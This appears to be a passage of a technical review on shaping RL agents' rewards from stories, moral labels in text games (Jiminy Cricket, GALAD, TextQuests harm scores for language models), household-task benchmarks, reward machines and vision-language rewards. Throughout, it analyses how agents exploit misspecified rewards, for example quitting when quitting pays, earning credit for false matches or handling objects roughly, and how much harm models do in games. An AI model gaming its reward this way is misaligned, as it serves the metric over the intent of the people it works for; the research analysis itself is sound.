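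The commonsense score shows that the agent learned to do what it was rewarded for, which is worth checking, but it doesn't independently measure whether those actions were sensible. The main text defines the score as the total intrinsic reward, which the agent was trained to collect. The appendix instead describes lists of events with points set by hand, such as 2 for eating the Pop-Tart and 2 for the shower, but every event on these lists is also in the corresponding story.

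In See Doctor, the baseline averaged 0.70 points. Each scored event is worth 2 points, so the baseline performed at most seven of them in 20 runs. One of these events is having a prescription. The baseline must therefore have won most of its games by buying medicine without one. The story agent averaged 6.70, so it usually performed at least three of the four scored events. The story clearly helped in this game, which is the closest Story Shaping comes to the pharmacy problem that Quixote was meant to solve.

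The evidence that the behaviour seemed more sensible comes from only a few judges. Peng and colleagues report a significant preference in *9:05* and Shopping but not in See Doctor. A stricter calculation is less favourable. If every judge with a preference had chosen at random, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would occur about 7% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 8 to 1 about 4% of the time. Across all three games, though, judges preferred the story agent 22 to 5, which is hard to attribute to chance even though some people judged more than one game. Judges found neither agent clearly easier to understand. In *9:05*, five chose the baseline and four the story agent, and some people who favoured the baseline said its shorter games were easier to follow.

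For the role-playing test, Peng and colleagues wrote stories for a thief, an adventurer, a bum and a thug, then showed people one agent trained on the story for a given role and one trained on a different story. People picked the right agent 58% of the time for the thief, 63% for the adventurer, 65% for the bum and 73% for the thug. They picked the wrong agent 12% to 24% of the time and otherwise couldn't tell. This is a better test of whether a story's content matters, because both agents had an incentive to make detours.

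However, the instructions told judges that for a thief they should choose actions like "steal gold" over ones like "beat dragon", so a judge who followed them needed only to spot the right object or verb. The test also measures whether people recognise a character, not whether the character behaves well. The thug, whose story is about killing someone, was the easiest to recognise.

### Stories written by ChatGPT

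For *9:05* and Shopping, the researchers gave ChatGPT little more than the opening description and asked what "I" would do before going to work or buying clothes. Its stories mention things that aren't in the games, such as a cup of coffee in *9:05* and directory listings at the mall. The agent got no reward for triples about these missing objects, because they never matched anything, but it learned from the rest and still won every game.

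Judges preferred the agent with ChatGPT's story to the baseline on common sense in 71% of comparisons for *9:05* and 63% for Shopping. In LIGHT, the figures were 83% for the adventurer, 65% for the thug and 57% for the thief, though the thief result was not significant. The thug row may have the wrong label. According to the appendix, ChatGPT could not write a story for the thug because of its restrictions on violence, but the appendix does include one for the bum, who is missing from the results.

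Missing objects were harmless here, but in Pharmacy World, losing a single event could lead to theft. This experiment did not include See Doctor, where the equivalent test would be a ChatGPT story in which the prescription failed to match.

The details that the graph omits can also include ChatGPT's mistakes. Its story for the bum gives the wrong direction to the Ruined House, which would matter if the agent had to copy the route. But the triple records only that there is gold in the house, and the agent finds the route itself.

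A follow-up, *Dialogue Shaping* (Zhou, Peng and Riedl, 2023), used ChatGPT as a source of hints. One ChatGPT session played a game character who knew the map, the objects and how to win. A second session questioned this character and wrote a graph from the answers, and the researchers kept only the triples with "you" as the subject. In one game, the agent learned the best policy after about 10,000 training steps instead of about 90,000. But the graph helped the agent reach a goal that the game already rewarded, and the researchers had put the solution in the first session's prompt.

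### Looser matching and its false positives

VerbAtlas frames can give some different verbs the same name, but they don't cover nouns. If the story mentions breakfast and the game has a Pop-Tart, the triples differ and the agent earns no reward for eating it. Accepting triples with similar meanings could help, but it would require choosing a similarity threshold, as in Robbery World, and risk rewarding the wrong thing.

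*UniGoal* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) matches graphs this way to help a robot find an object in a house. The robot compares a graph of its goal with a graph of what it has seen, using vectors for the labels. The best available match may be the wrong object, so the robot checks the object as it approaches and keeps a blacklist of matches that turned out to be wrong. Removing the blacklist lowered a measure combining success and efficiency from 23.7 to 17.3. The robot can look elsewhere after a false match, but a learning agent has already been rewarded for it and will try to get that reward again.

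*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in three games, giving them extra reward when their behaviour was similar to a written instruction. Similarity scores can fail to distinguish "take the red pill" from "take the blue pill", so an agent can be rewarded for the wrong action. In all three games, agents with either of two such rewards did worse than an agent with no extra reward. In a controlled comparison, adding false rewards hurt learning more than removing true ones. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) had found the same.

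Exact matching may therefore be safer for learning, since its usual mistake is to miss a match, but the deletions in Pharmacy World showed that it isn't always safer for the agent's conduct.

Recent work with graphs uses both strict and approximate matching. *Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to describe an image as a graph and gives partial credit for similar words. *MomaGraph* (2025) compares the relations in household-task graphs by meaning. *SceneGraphVLM* (2026) matches relations strictly and penalizes objects and relations that the image doesn't support. Story Shaping has no such penalty, and adding one would be hard because a story leaves out most of what an agent may legitimately do.

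Some work on question answering also still uses exact matching. *Explore-on-Graph* (2026) rewards a language model for the share of triples in a correct chain of reasoning that it reproduces in full. This is nearly Story Shaping's count divided by the total. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) found that a looser reward for overlapping words was less effective than one based on paths through a graph.

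A language model could also judge the match. In *RANGER* (2026), an agent searches a knowledge graph for the answer to a question, and a language model scores the path it takes. This replaces a fixed rule that rewards every path to the answer equally, whether or not the steps support it. A similar judge for Story Shaping could accept a Pop-Tart as breakfast and tell a red pill from a blue one. But given only the triples, it could not tell whether the agent got dressed before showering, or that the hot water in the story didn't help. For that, it would need the story and a record of the agent's actions.

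## Text games with moral labels: Jiminy Cricket and its successors

Story Shaping rewarded an agent only when two programs described an event in the same words. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, avoided this matching problem by reading the source code of 25 commercial text games and labelling the events they considered good or bad. An agent steered by a moral classifier then did less harm in these games than an unsteered agent and made about as much progress. Other researchers have since reused the labels, most recently to measure how much harm language models do when they play. The method works because the games' programmers had already written code that recognises each event, whereas a robot in a kitchen has no such code.

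### What a game's author has already supplied

The observations and commands in a text game are already in words, so a model trained on prose can judge both directly. The games built to test the normative prior had only 12 locations. The games in Jiminy Cricket came from Infocom, a leading publisher of the 1980s, and together they have 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects.

One room in *Seastalker*, a game about an undersea research station, shows how much the game's author has already done for an agent. The game's data for this room, the "reception area", list its exits (north to the centre of the dome, west to the dormitory, east to the administration building), the crew members in it, and the words a player may use for it. A parser, the part of the game that interprets commands, reduces whatever the player types to a verb and its objects. Software can also fill in command templates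 with the objects in the room to list the commands that would change something. A robot's designer would have to build or train a substitute for each of these.

Events are just as explicit. In *The Lurking Horror*, set on a university campus, the player can attack a window, and the code allows for four outcomes:

- Bare hands only make a noise.
- An object that isn't a weapon bounces off.
- A window that is already cracked gets little worse.
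- Otherwise, the game records the damage and prints "You smash the glass".

Hendrycks and colleagues added an identifier to the last outcome. The game prints it whenever the window breaks, and the identifier links to a label for property damage. That line of code is therefore an event detector, a program that reports whether a described event has occurred. The game's author had already defined this part of the event mapping in the 1980s by deciding which actions, in which states, count as breaking the window, so the annotators only had to decide that breaking it was bad.

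### Six months of reading source code

The Jiminy Cricket games contain more than 400,000 lines of code in an old language called ZIL, so ordinary crowd workers couldn't label them. A team of graduate and undergraduate students learned ZIL and spent six months going through the code. They produced 3,712 annotations, roughly one for every hundred lines.

Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale of 1 to 3.

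| Degree | Bad for others | Good for others | Bad for the agent | Good for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | killing a person | saving a life | being killed | having one's life saved |
| 2 | theft, injury | helping someone altruistically | being hurt | a brief positive experience |
| 1 | trespassing, lying | feeding a piranha | minor discomfort | brushing one's teeth |

A failed attempt counts one degree less than the act itself, but never less than 1.

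The students labelled an event if it was relevant under any of five moral traditions, including utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Their labels are *pro tanto*, which means they record a bad aspect of an act even if something else outweighs it. Smashing a window to escape a fire would still count against the agent. This rule also makes it feasible to label code, because the player's reason for breaking the window isn't in the line of code that breaks it.

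To check for consistency, two annotators independently labelled the same 42 scenarios. They agreed on the broad category every time and on the degree 95% of the time. But they received scenarios already extracted from the code, so the check didn't test whether they would have picked out the same lines.

The labels also showed that the games' own scores are a poor guide to conduct. In walkthroughs written by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

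### A penalty for commands that sound immoral

Hendrycks and colleagues meant the labels for evaluation only, since nobody could give an agent such dense feedback in practice. For guidance during play they used RoBERTa, a language model, after further training on everyday scenarios with moral judgements attached. They combined it with an existing agent called CALM, in which a small language model proposes commands and a second network estimates the value Q(s, a) of each. The new agent replaces that value with

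Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 × I(a),

where I(a) is 1 if the classifier's score for the command is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

CALM picks each command with a probability proportional to e^Q, so the penalty makes a command about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others. Subtracting the penalty also avoids the flaw in the normative prior's GG-shaped method, where multiplying by a negative score could reverse the classifier's effect.

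The classifier was not very reliable. Given one harmful command and one harmless one, it rated the harmful one worse 72.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers used the games' labels to set the threshold so that it would block 10% of harmless commands. A designer without labels would need another way to set it.

Each agent played every game from five starting points, with up to 100 commands per attempt. The harm score adds up the degree of each action that was bad for others.

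| Agent | Harm per attempt | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| random choice among CALM's proposals | 2.75 | 0.9% |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| CALM with the moral classifier | 1.90 | 3.6% |
| CALM with the true labels | 0.13 | 3.5% |
| expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

The classifier reduced harm by 39%. (The paper's text gives 64%, which its table doesn't support.) About half of the reduction comes from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, where CALM did an unusual amount of harm. Across the other 23, harm fell by about a quarter. The researchers say the agent behaved better without losing performance, which is true, but it earned less than 4% of the points, so its performance had little room to fall.

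The row for the true labels is the best argument for using text games. With perfect information about which commands were harmful, the agent avoided almost all harm and lost very little of its score. The penalty therefore works, and the remaining harm must come from the classifier or the text it reads. This would be hard to show so clearly if the event detector also made mistakes.

However, the agent with the true labels got them by trying every proposed command in the game before choosing one. A robot can't check whether taking an item from a shop counts as theft by taking it first, because it can't undo the action.

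The ordinary classifier, by contrast, reads only the command, with "I" in front and a full stop at the end. In the circus game *Ballyhoo*, a blind guard takes off his sunglasses and the agent types "get glasses". The command fails, and its label is attempted theft. The agent then types "go west", which takes it into a tent that is off limits, and the label is trespassing. The classifier reads only "I get glasses." and "I go west.", and even one that judged those sentences perfectly would let both through. A text game therefore still needs an event mapping, because whether an action counts as theft depends on the state as well as the command, as it did for the loaf in the bakery.

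A penalty in the reward arrives after the act, so it could use this information. When Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each harmful act, harm was 2.15 with the classifier and 1.26 with the true labels. Both figures are worse than those for the penalty on Q, perhaps because the agent must do harm before it can learn from the penalty. A penalty of 0.5 may also be too small to outweigh the points the agent can earn.

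### GALAD: proposing fewer bad commands

*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gave the moral model more context. Its agent, GALAD, relies on Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations (for example, that killing a bear is wrong). With 11 billion parameters, Delphi is too large to consult at every step, and *Zork I* alone allows on the order of 100 trillion commands per step.

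They therefore used Delphi once, in advance, to train a model about a hundredth of its size to propose commands. The training examples came from records of people and programs playing other games. Delphi took each command with the two latest observations and estimated P(bad), the probability that the command was bad. Each example's training weight was proportional to 1 − P(bad). If Delphi gave 0.9 for hitting a guard and 0.1 for greeting him, the greeting would count nine times as much. The agent then chose among the small model's proposals and learned from the game's score alone.

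The weight can fall to zero but no lower, so the small model copies bad commands less often but doesn't learn to avoid them. Quixote's importance weights had the same limit.

GALAD's harm score was 1.26, 15% lower than the 1.48 of the earlier agent with the moral classifier. The paper's abstract reports a 25% reduction, but that is in harm divided by progress. The earlier agent had also learned to propose commands from fewer game records than GALAD. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained it on the same records, its harm score rose to 2.16, so Delphi's filtering may have reduced harm by more than these percentages suggest.

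These scores ignore how serious each act was, because the researchers checked the labels and found the degrees too noisy. They showed crowd workers 210 labelled scenes, each with the 15 turns that led up to it, and collected five judgements per scene. The workers considered 81% of the scenes morally relevant. They agreed with the students on whether an act was good or bad 67% of the time, but on the full label, including its target and degree, only 24%.

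That is far below the 95% agreement between the two annotators. The workers had the students' examples to guide them, but they could also see what had led up to each act, while the students judged it without that context. Any two workers gave the same full label only 35% of the time. The labels therefore seem to be a fair guide to which events matter, but they are probably poor at showing how much each one matters. Since all 210 scenes already had a label, the study couldn't reveal harmful events that the students had missed.

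In both cases, the moral judgements came from people. The students labelled particular lines of code, and Delphi was trained on judgements about situations in general. Unlike the students' labels, Delphi can be used in a new game without anyone reading the game's code, but measuring how well it does there requires labelling that game too.

### Language models in the same games

Current language models can start playing without the trial-and-error learning that CALM and GALAD needed for each game. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave 22 models up to 500 commands in each of the 25 games, with the full history of play in view. The models could also return to any earlier point, as human players do with saved games. In a second run, they could read the official hint booklets. Progress is the share of hand-labelled checkpoints a model reached, and harm is again the sum of the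 degrees of its harmful acts.

| Model | Progress, no hints | Progress, with hints | Harm, no hints | Harm, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 7.7% | 7.4 | 7.0 |

No model finished a game without hints, and GPT-5 finished five with hints. These models are from 2025, and 2026 models would probably get further.

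Per command, GPT-5 without hints did about as much harm as CALM, which had no moral guidance (0.034 against 0.031). GPT-5 may still have better moral judgement, because the games can require harm. An expert walkthrough played from the beginning has an average harm score of 22.8. If both studies count the same acts, GPT-5's score of 21.8 at 70% progress is about what winning seems to require. The models were also told to finish the game, with no mention of harm, and a decent person given the same instructions would attack a monster that stood in the way.

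But the games leave agents some choice about how much harm they do. Without hints, Grok 4 and o3 made almost the same progress, but Grok 4 did 63% more harm. With hints, o3 made twice as much progress and did slightly less harm. Each figure comes from a single run through the games, so small differences mean little, though the gap in harm between the two models appears both with and without hints.

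Harm scores from longer runs need careful interpretation. Phan and colleagues let five models continue from 500 to 800 commands. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing without hints, gained only 2.2 percentage points of progress from the extra commands, while its harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8. The other four models showed no such jump. The researchers observed that models tend to repeat earlier actions as the history grows. A model stuck on a harmful command would add to its harm score with each repetition, so the total would reflect poor memory more than bad values.

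Running the same games with an instruction to avoid unnecessary harm would help. A model that still did as much harm would be either failing to recognise it or ignoring the instruction, and the labels would show which acts were involved.

### From the text game to the kitchen

Text games let researchers study moral judgement without first solving perception. This is useful only if what an agent learns in text carries over to a world where it has to see and move. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) tested this transfer for household chores by pairing text games with simulated rooms that contain the same tasks.

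In the text version, heating a potato takes one command. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) still uses this version and gives the agent only ten kinds of command, including "heat [object] with [object]". In the simulated room, the agent sees images and has to move ahead, turn, look down, open the microwave and so on.

Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent in the text games by having it imitate a rule-based expert, after reinforcement learning had made almost no progress. They then moved it to the simulated rooms without further training. An object detector turned each image into a sentence, such as a list of the items on a table, and a controller turned each text command into movements.

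| Where the agent worked | Success in familiar rooms | Success in new rooms |
|---|---|---|
| text game | 40% | 35% |
| simulated room, perfect detection and navigation | 37% | 26% |
| simulated room, learned detector and route planner | 19% | 10% |
| the same, with goals in people's own words | 8% | 3% |

The second row supports the shortcut, since much of what the agent learned from text still works when perfect detection and navigation link the words to the world. In a separate comparison, also with perfect detection and navigation, an agent trained only on text succeeded in 34.3% of tasks in new rooms, compared with 23.1% for one trained only in the simulated rooms. Text training was also about seven times faster. But the agent trained in the simulated rooms did better in rooms it already knew, succeeding in 33.6% of tasks, compared with 27.1% for the text-trained agent.

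In the third row, without the shortcut, a detector and a route planner had to supply the link, and success in new rooms fell from 26% to 10%. A better detector would recover some of this loss, and today's detectors are better than those of 2020. Some of the loss between the first two rows has a different cause, which is that the text game allows actions the room doesn't, such as putting a large pot into a small microwave.

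Even the 10% depended on a lot of work by hand. The researchers gave both worlds a shared formal description of each scene, wrote the sentence templates, trained the detector on images from the simulator, and supplied a map of the furniture in every room. People's own wording also caused trouble. The goals in the last row contain 66 verbs and 189 nouns that the agent had not seen in training, such as "chill" where the text games use "cool".

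ALFWorld measures whether the right object ended up in the right place and condition, and its tasks don't involve norms. An agent that heats the potato succeeds even if the potato belongs to someone else. Labeling theft would require knowing who owns each object, but the detector reports only "mug 1" or "tomato 2". Labeling trespassing would require knowing which rooms are private. In an Infocom game, the author wrote such facts into the code or the text. In a real house, someone would have to tell the agent these facts, or the agent would have to infer them from visible clues, such as a closed door or a name on a lunchbox.

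Ammanabrolu and colleagues are cautious about this step. They write that agents trained in text suit domains where language itself changes the world, and that later work in this line is "not directly relevant to robotics". It is more relevant to software agents, which already act through text by typing commands or sending messages. But software agents lack the code that Infocom's games supplied for identifying what an action did, such as whether a deleted file was someone's only copy.

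## Household tasks: one described event and many actions

In ALFWorld, heating a potato takes one command in the text games but about eight actions in the simulated kitchen. A reward for "she heated the potato" therefore depends on choices that the sentence doesn't specify, such as when the heating is over and what the agent may do before then. With the reward values from Robbery World, an event that takes four actions can be worth less to an agent than giving up. Researchers have several remedies, but most still need a person to decide where events begin and end.

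### One potato at three levels

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) recorded 8,055 demonstrations of household tasks in simulated rooms, which ALFWorld later reused. At least three people described each demonstration with a one-sentence goal and step-by-step instructions. These descriptions are orders to a robot, not stories, but the gap between words and actions is much the same.

One goal is "Place a slice of cooked potato onto the counter." The person who wrote it needed 11 instructions to explain how to do it: walk to the table, pick up the knife, slice the potato, carry the knife to the counter, put it down, go back to the table, pick up a slice, take it to the microwave, cook it, take it to the counter and put it down.

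The cooking instruction reads "Put the potato slice into the microwave, cook it, pick it back up." ALFRED's agent has 13 primitive actions, of which five move it or turn its camera, seven handle objects and one ends the episode. Following the instruction carefully would take eight steps: Open, Put, Close, ToggleOn, ToggleOff, Open, Pickup and Close. For each step, the agent must also mark the object's outline in its camera image.

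This task is longer than most. The average task has one goal sentence, 7.5 sub-goals, each with its own instruction, and 50 actions, so each instruction covers about seven actions.

The instructions line up with the actions because of how Shridhar and colleagues made the dataset. A planning program first produced the actions, using rules the researchers had written about how the rooms work. The researchers then divided each video at the planner's sub-goals, and workers wrote one instruction per segment. Stories don't mark where one sub-goal ends and the next begins.

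Even with the marks, the task was hard for the agents of 2019. The best one completed 4% of tasks in familiar rooms and under 1% in new ones, while people completed 91% in new rooms. But when the researchers replayed the expert's actions up to the start of the heating, the agent scored 85% on heating in familiar rooms. It mostly struggled to find and pick up objects and to keep track of what it had done, sometimes heating the same egg several times. Today's agents are presumably much better, and ALFRED is still in use. *AgentSpec* (2026) tests agents on seven of its tasks and gives them a list of the objects within 1.5 metres.

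### When is the potato heated?

People can divide the same activity into larger or smaller parts. *Event structure in perception and conception* (Zacks and Tversky, 2001) argues that events have parts, as objects do, and that the parts form a hierarchy. Psychologists test this by showing people a film twice and asking them to mark the largest natural units on one viewing and the smallest on the other. *The shape of action* (Hard, Recchia and Tversky, 2011) reports that the small units fit inside the large ones, for example in a film of someone making a bed. So people broadly agree on the structure, but a storyteller can describe the event at any level of it.

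The level of detail in a story affects which actions a reward encourages. "She heated the potato" could end when the microwave comes on, when the potato slice is taken out, or when the door is shut. If the reward arrives when the microwave comes on, the agent has no reason to shut the door afterwards. It still has a reason to take the slice out, because it can't put it on the counter otherwise. The same distinction between steps that later steps require and steps they don't decided which deletions were harmless in Pharmacy World.

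ALFRED avoids the question by checking only the final state. The potato task has four conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on a counter, and the same slice is both hot and on the counter. An agent that puts a cold slice on the counter gets half credit. None of the conditions involves the microwave door or the knife.

The instructions don't reliably fill this gap. Three people watched the same video of a cloth being washed in a bathroom sink, and only one said to turn the water off. If success depends only on a clean cloth in the right place, as the potato example suggests, an agent could leave the tap running and still succeed.

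### When quitting pays better

Suppose that an event earns 2, every other action costs 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, as in Robbery World. Suppose also that the episode ends with the event. The arithmetic below is only an illustration, since most events in Robbery World lead on to others and Harrison and colleagues scale each reward by word similarity. If the agent needs k preparatory steps, the event is worth

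−(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ᵏ⁻¹) + 2 × 0.9ᵏ = 12 × 0.9ᵏ − 10.

If the agent can instead end the episode in one unrewarded step, quitting is worth −1. Reaching the event is worth more than quitting only if the event's reward is above 9 / 0.9ᵏ − 10.

| Preparatory steps | Value of doing the event | Reward needed to beat quitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.28 | 1.11 |
| 3 | −1.25 | 2.35 |
| 6 (an average ALFRED instruction) | −3.62 | 6.94 |
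| 49 (an average ALFRED task) | −9.93 | about 1,560 |

With two preparatory steps, the agent goes ahead, because losing 0.28 is better than losing 1. With three, it quits.

A designer could raise the reward, but she would have to know how many actions each event takes in this kitchen, and that information isn't in the story. She could also remove the penalty per step. Every event would then have a positive value and the agent would have no reason to quit, but only the discount would give it a reason to finish quickly.

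The amount of detail in the story has the same kind of effect. If an event such as heating a potato takes seven actions and only the last earns a reward, the event is worth −3.62, so the agent quits. If the storyteller also mentions what happens at the third and fifth actions, and each mention earns 2, the same seven actions are worth 0.78 and the agent continues.

### Options and reward machines

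An agent could also treat the whole event as a single choice. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) call such a course of behaviour, such as picking up an object or going to lunch, an option. An option consists of the states where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. With an option for heating a slice, the agent makes one decision at the microwave instead of eight.

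This makes learning easier, since a reward at the end of the option counts directly towards the decision to start it. But quitting is still better, because the method still counts the time an option takes against it, and seven actions remain worth −3.62.

The stopping rule is the event boundary, and somebody has to supply it. An earlier version of the work, *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, allows options that a designer provides, options that the agent learns, and mixtures of the two. Sutton and colleagues propose using subgoals to improve options but don't commit to any one way of building a hierarchy. Programs can search for subgoals automatically, for example by looking for doorways that connect two parts of a building, but the layout of a shop doesn't show when a customer has paid.

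A reward machine tracks progress through a task as events occur, and its labelling function sets the boundaries between stages. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of delivering mail in an office, where the machine has two states and moves to the second when the agent gets the mail. Everything before then is one stage, however many steps it takes, and the person who wrote the label "gets the mail" decided when it ends.

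Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that users usually have to program the reward anyway, so the agent may as well see the program and learn from its structure. This argument is fair when a person writes the reward, but it is less helpful when the reward is supposed to come from stories.

The one advantage of a reward machine over a list of rewarded events is that each of its states can carry a complete reward function. A designer can therefore penalise an action throughout one stage of a task, such as running while the agent holds the knife, and lift the penalty once the agent puts the knife down.

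### Scoring every frame

Most recent work in robotics tries to close the gap between one described event and many actions by rewarding the agent throughout the task. A progress model takes a video of the robot and estimates how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The reward for an action is the change in that estimate. Without discounting, an agent that loses progress and then regains it gets zero net reward, so it can't accumulate reward by repeating the cycle.

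Such a model needs examples in which every frame has a score, and the easiest score to obtain is how far through the demonstration the frame comes. ALFRED's agents already had a simple version of the model, trained to predict t/T, the current step divided by the length of the demonstration. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for successful demonstrations, in a dataset of over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. It adds comparisons between recordings, so that the model can also learn from failures, and plays some recordings backwards to show progress being undone. In its experiments, robots trained or guided with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best alternative.

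Using the clock still requires some human work because some operators had kept recording after the task was finished. Liang and colleagues sampled ten recordings from each source to determine where the task ended.

Elapsed time is also a doubtful measure of progress. If a person spends 20 of 50 frames waiting for the microwave, the score rises by 40 percentage points while nothing moves. *ProcVLM* (2026) makes this objection and replaces elapsed time with automatically generated subtask labels. The usual tests may not reveal the problem. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), for instance, measures how well a model's scores agree with the order of the frames, so a model that had learned only to estimate elapsed time would do very well.

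Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, use people for the boundaries and a formula for the rest. The user gives the model a list of subtasks in order. The model picks the one in progress, estimates how much of it is complete, and calculates

progress = (subtasks completed + share of the current one) / total subtasks.

A robot halfway through the seventh of nine subtasks in building a model airplane scores 6.5/9. If it drops a screw, its score falls to 6/9, and it keeps the credit for the six finished subtasks. To train the model, annotators mark where each subtask ends and which stretches went badly. This took them 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes for entering scores directly.

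These labels seem to be worth the effort. Cao and colleagues trained one version of Robometer on its own targets and another on theirs, then showed each version pairs of moments from the same subtask, one well executed and one badly. The version trained on their targets scored the better moment higher 84% of the time for the airplane, compared with 64% for the other version, and 87% of the time for a toy car, compared with 76%. The list of subtasks also helps a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-6. Its typical error in estimating overall progress on the toy car fell from 1.58 subtasks out of ten to 0.52 when it first chose the current subtask from the list.

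The evidence that better scores improve robots' performance is weaker. Cao and colleagues had robots learn from recordings, giving more weight to the actions that raised the score. Over two rounds on both toys, these robots succeeded in 31 of 48 trials, against 21 of 48 for robots that copied every action equally. Each comparison used only 12 trials per method.

Other results also suggest that progress models depend on what people tell them. *ProgressCompass* (2026) finds that current models' estimates are far from the true progress even when the models are given everything that has happened so far, but that the right context cuts each model's error by 77% to 82%. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested 14 vision-language models on single images and found them sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and poor at recognising when an image doesn't contain the answer. People also partly choose how the estimate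 is requested. For example, one prompt in *SOLE-R1* (2026) includes an instruction to give a conservative estimate if the model is unsure.

Grana counts all subtasks equally, so the list also determines how much each part of the task is worth. Inserting the screw is one of nine subtasks, or 11% of the total. If a user splits it into picking up the screw, lining it up and pushing it in, the list has eleven subtasks and the same work is worth 27%. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the list expresses the user's preferred order and level of detail.

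A score based on elapsed time, t/T, at least rewards time that people chose to spend. If every demonstrator waits in line at a pharmacy, the score rises while they wait. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends models in which waiting can appear as a plateau. That is sensible when waiting for a microwave, but at the pharmacy it would remove the reward for queueing unless somebody put "wait in line" on the list.

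### Gently

Peng and colleagues wanted stories to teach an agent both what to achieve and "how that effect is achieved". Sometimes the how is an extra event, like having a shower before work. But "she gently put the glass on the table" describes the same event as "she put the glass on the table". The difference is spread over all the actions that make up the event, so a reward given only for the finished event would be the same in both cases.

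It can even discourage gentleness. With the values from Robbery World, an agent earns 2 for dropping the glass onto the table in one action, but −0.28 for lowering it gently if that takes two extra steps. The agent would lower the glass gently only if the penalty for roughness exceeded 2.28.

An option could handle the glass the right way if a person wrote or demonstrated its policy. If the agent learns the policy itself, and its only subgoal is to have the glass on the table, it will find the quick way. A reward machine can penalise hard contact while the agent holds the glass, but its labelling function must be able to detect hard contact, which requires a sensor and a limit above which contact counts as hard. ALFRED has neither, and it measures how an agent works only by counting its actions and ending the episode after more than ten failed actions, such as walking into a wall.

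Progress models face a similar difficulty because they mostly work from video. Zhang and colleagues say many can miss small changes, such as an unstable grip, and suggest adding force and touch sensors. They also note that human annotators can judge things that are hard to infer from time or object positions, such as whether contact is acceptable.

Grana's annotators already mark stretches of poor execution, and they could mark rough handling in the same way. Robots that copy recordings would then copy the rough stretches less, because the method gives less weight to actions that add little progress. But a rough job would still earn the same total score as a gentle one, because the score rises more slowly during a marked stretch but still reaches full credit if the subtask succeeds. Annotators would also have to decide how rough is too rough for an egg or a frying pan, because the word "gently"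 doesn't specify a limit.

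## Vision-language models as event recognisers

A vision-language model, which learns from images or videos paired with text, can check whether an event has happened, such as a robot putting a glass on a table. It takes a picture of what the agent has done and a description of the event, and computes a score for how well the two match. That score becomes the reward, so nobody has to list the states and actions that count as the event. Agents have learned to kneel, hunt cows and open drawers this way. The models make more mistakes when success depends on a small or hidden detail, and no model can distinguish buying from stealing if both produce the same picture.

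### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training on captioned images moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine between the two vectors directly as a reward:

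R(s) = (image vector · text vector) / (length of image vector × length of text vector)

Quixote used the same cosine similarity to compare story sentences with action labels. A vision-language model computes one of the vectors from camera input, so the designer doesn't need to label every action.

Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of numbers. Here are some invented ones with three, standing roughly for the robot, its pose, and something the text doesn't mention, such as the lighting:

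- the text "a humanoid robot kneeling" = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- a picture of the robot kneeling in odd light = (0.48, 0.64, 0.6)
- a picture of the robot standing in ordinary light = (0.96, 0.28, 0)

All three vectors have length 1, so each cosine is the sum of the products of matching components. It is 0.288 + 0.512 = 0.80 for kneeling and 0.576 + 0.224 = 0.80 for standing. The agent has no reason to kneel, because the odd light cancels the benefit of the right pose.

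Rocamonde and colleagues suggest adding a second text, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal. For the kneeling task it is "a humanoid robot", say (1, 0, 0). The method draws a line through the baseline vector b and the goal vector g, finds the point p on the line nearest to the picture's vector, and computes

R(s) = 1 − ½ × |p − g|².

The kneeling picture lies 90% of the way from b to g, and the standing picture 30%. Their rewards are 0.996 and 0.804, so the kneeling picture now gets the higher reward. The line could also leave out something that matters, so the full method replaces p with a mixture, αp + (1 − α)s, where s is the picture's own vector. With α = 0, the reward is the plain cosine again.

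### One sentence per pose

Rocamonde and colleagues tried eight poses with a simulated humanoid robot, using the first prompt they wrote for each. They used a CLIP model trained on LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, and did not train it further. One researcher watched 100 recordings per pose and counted a recording as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

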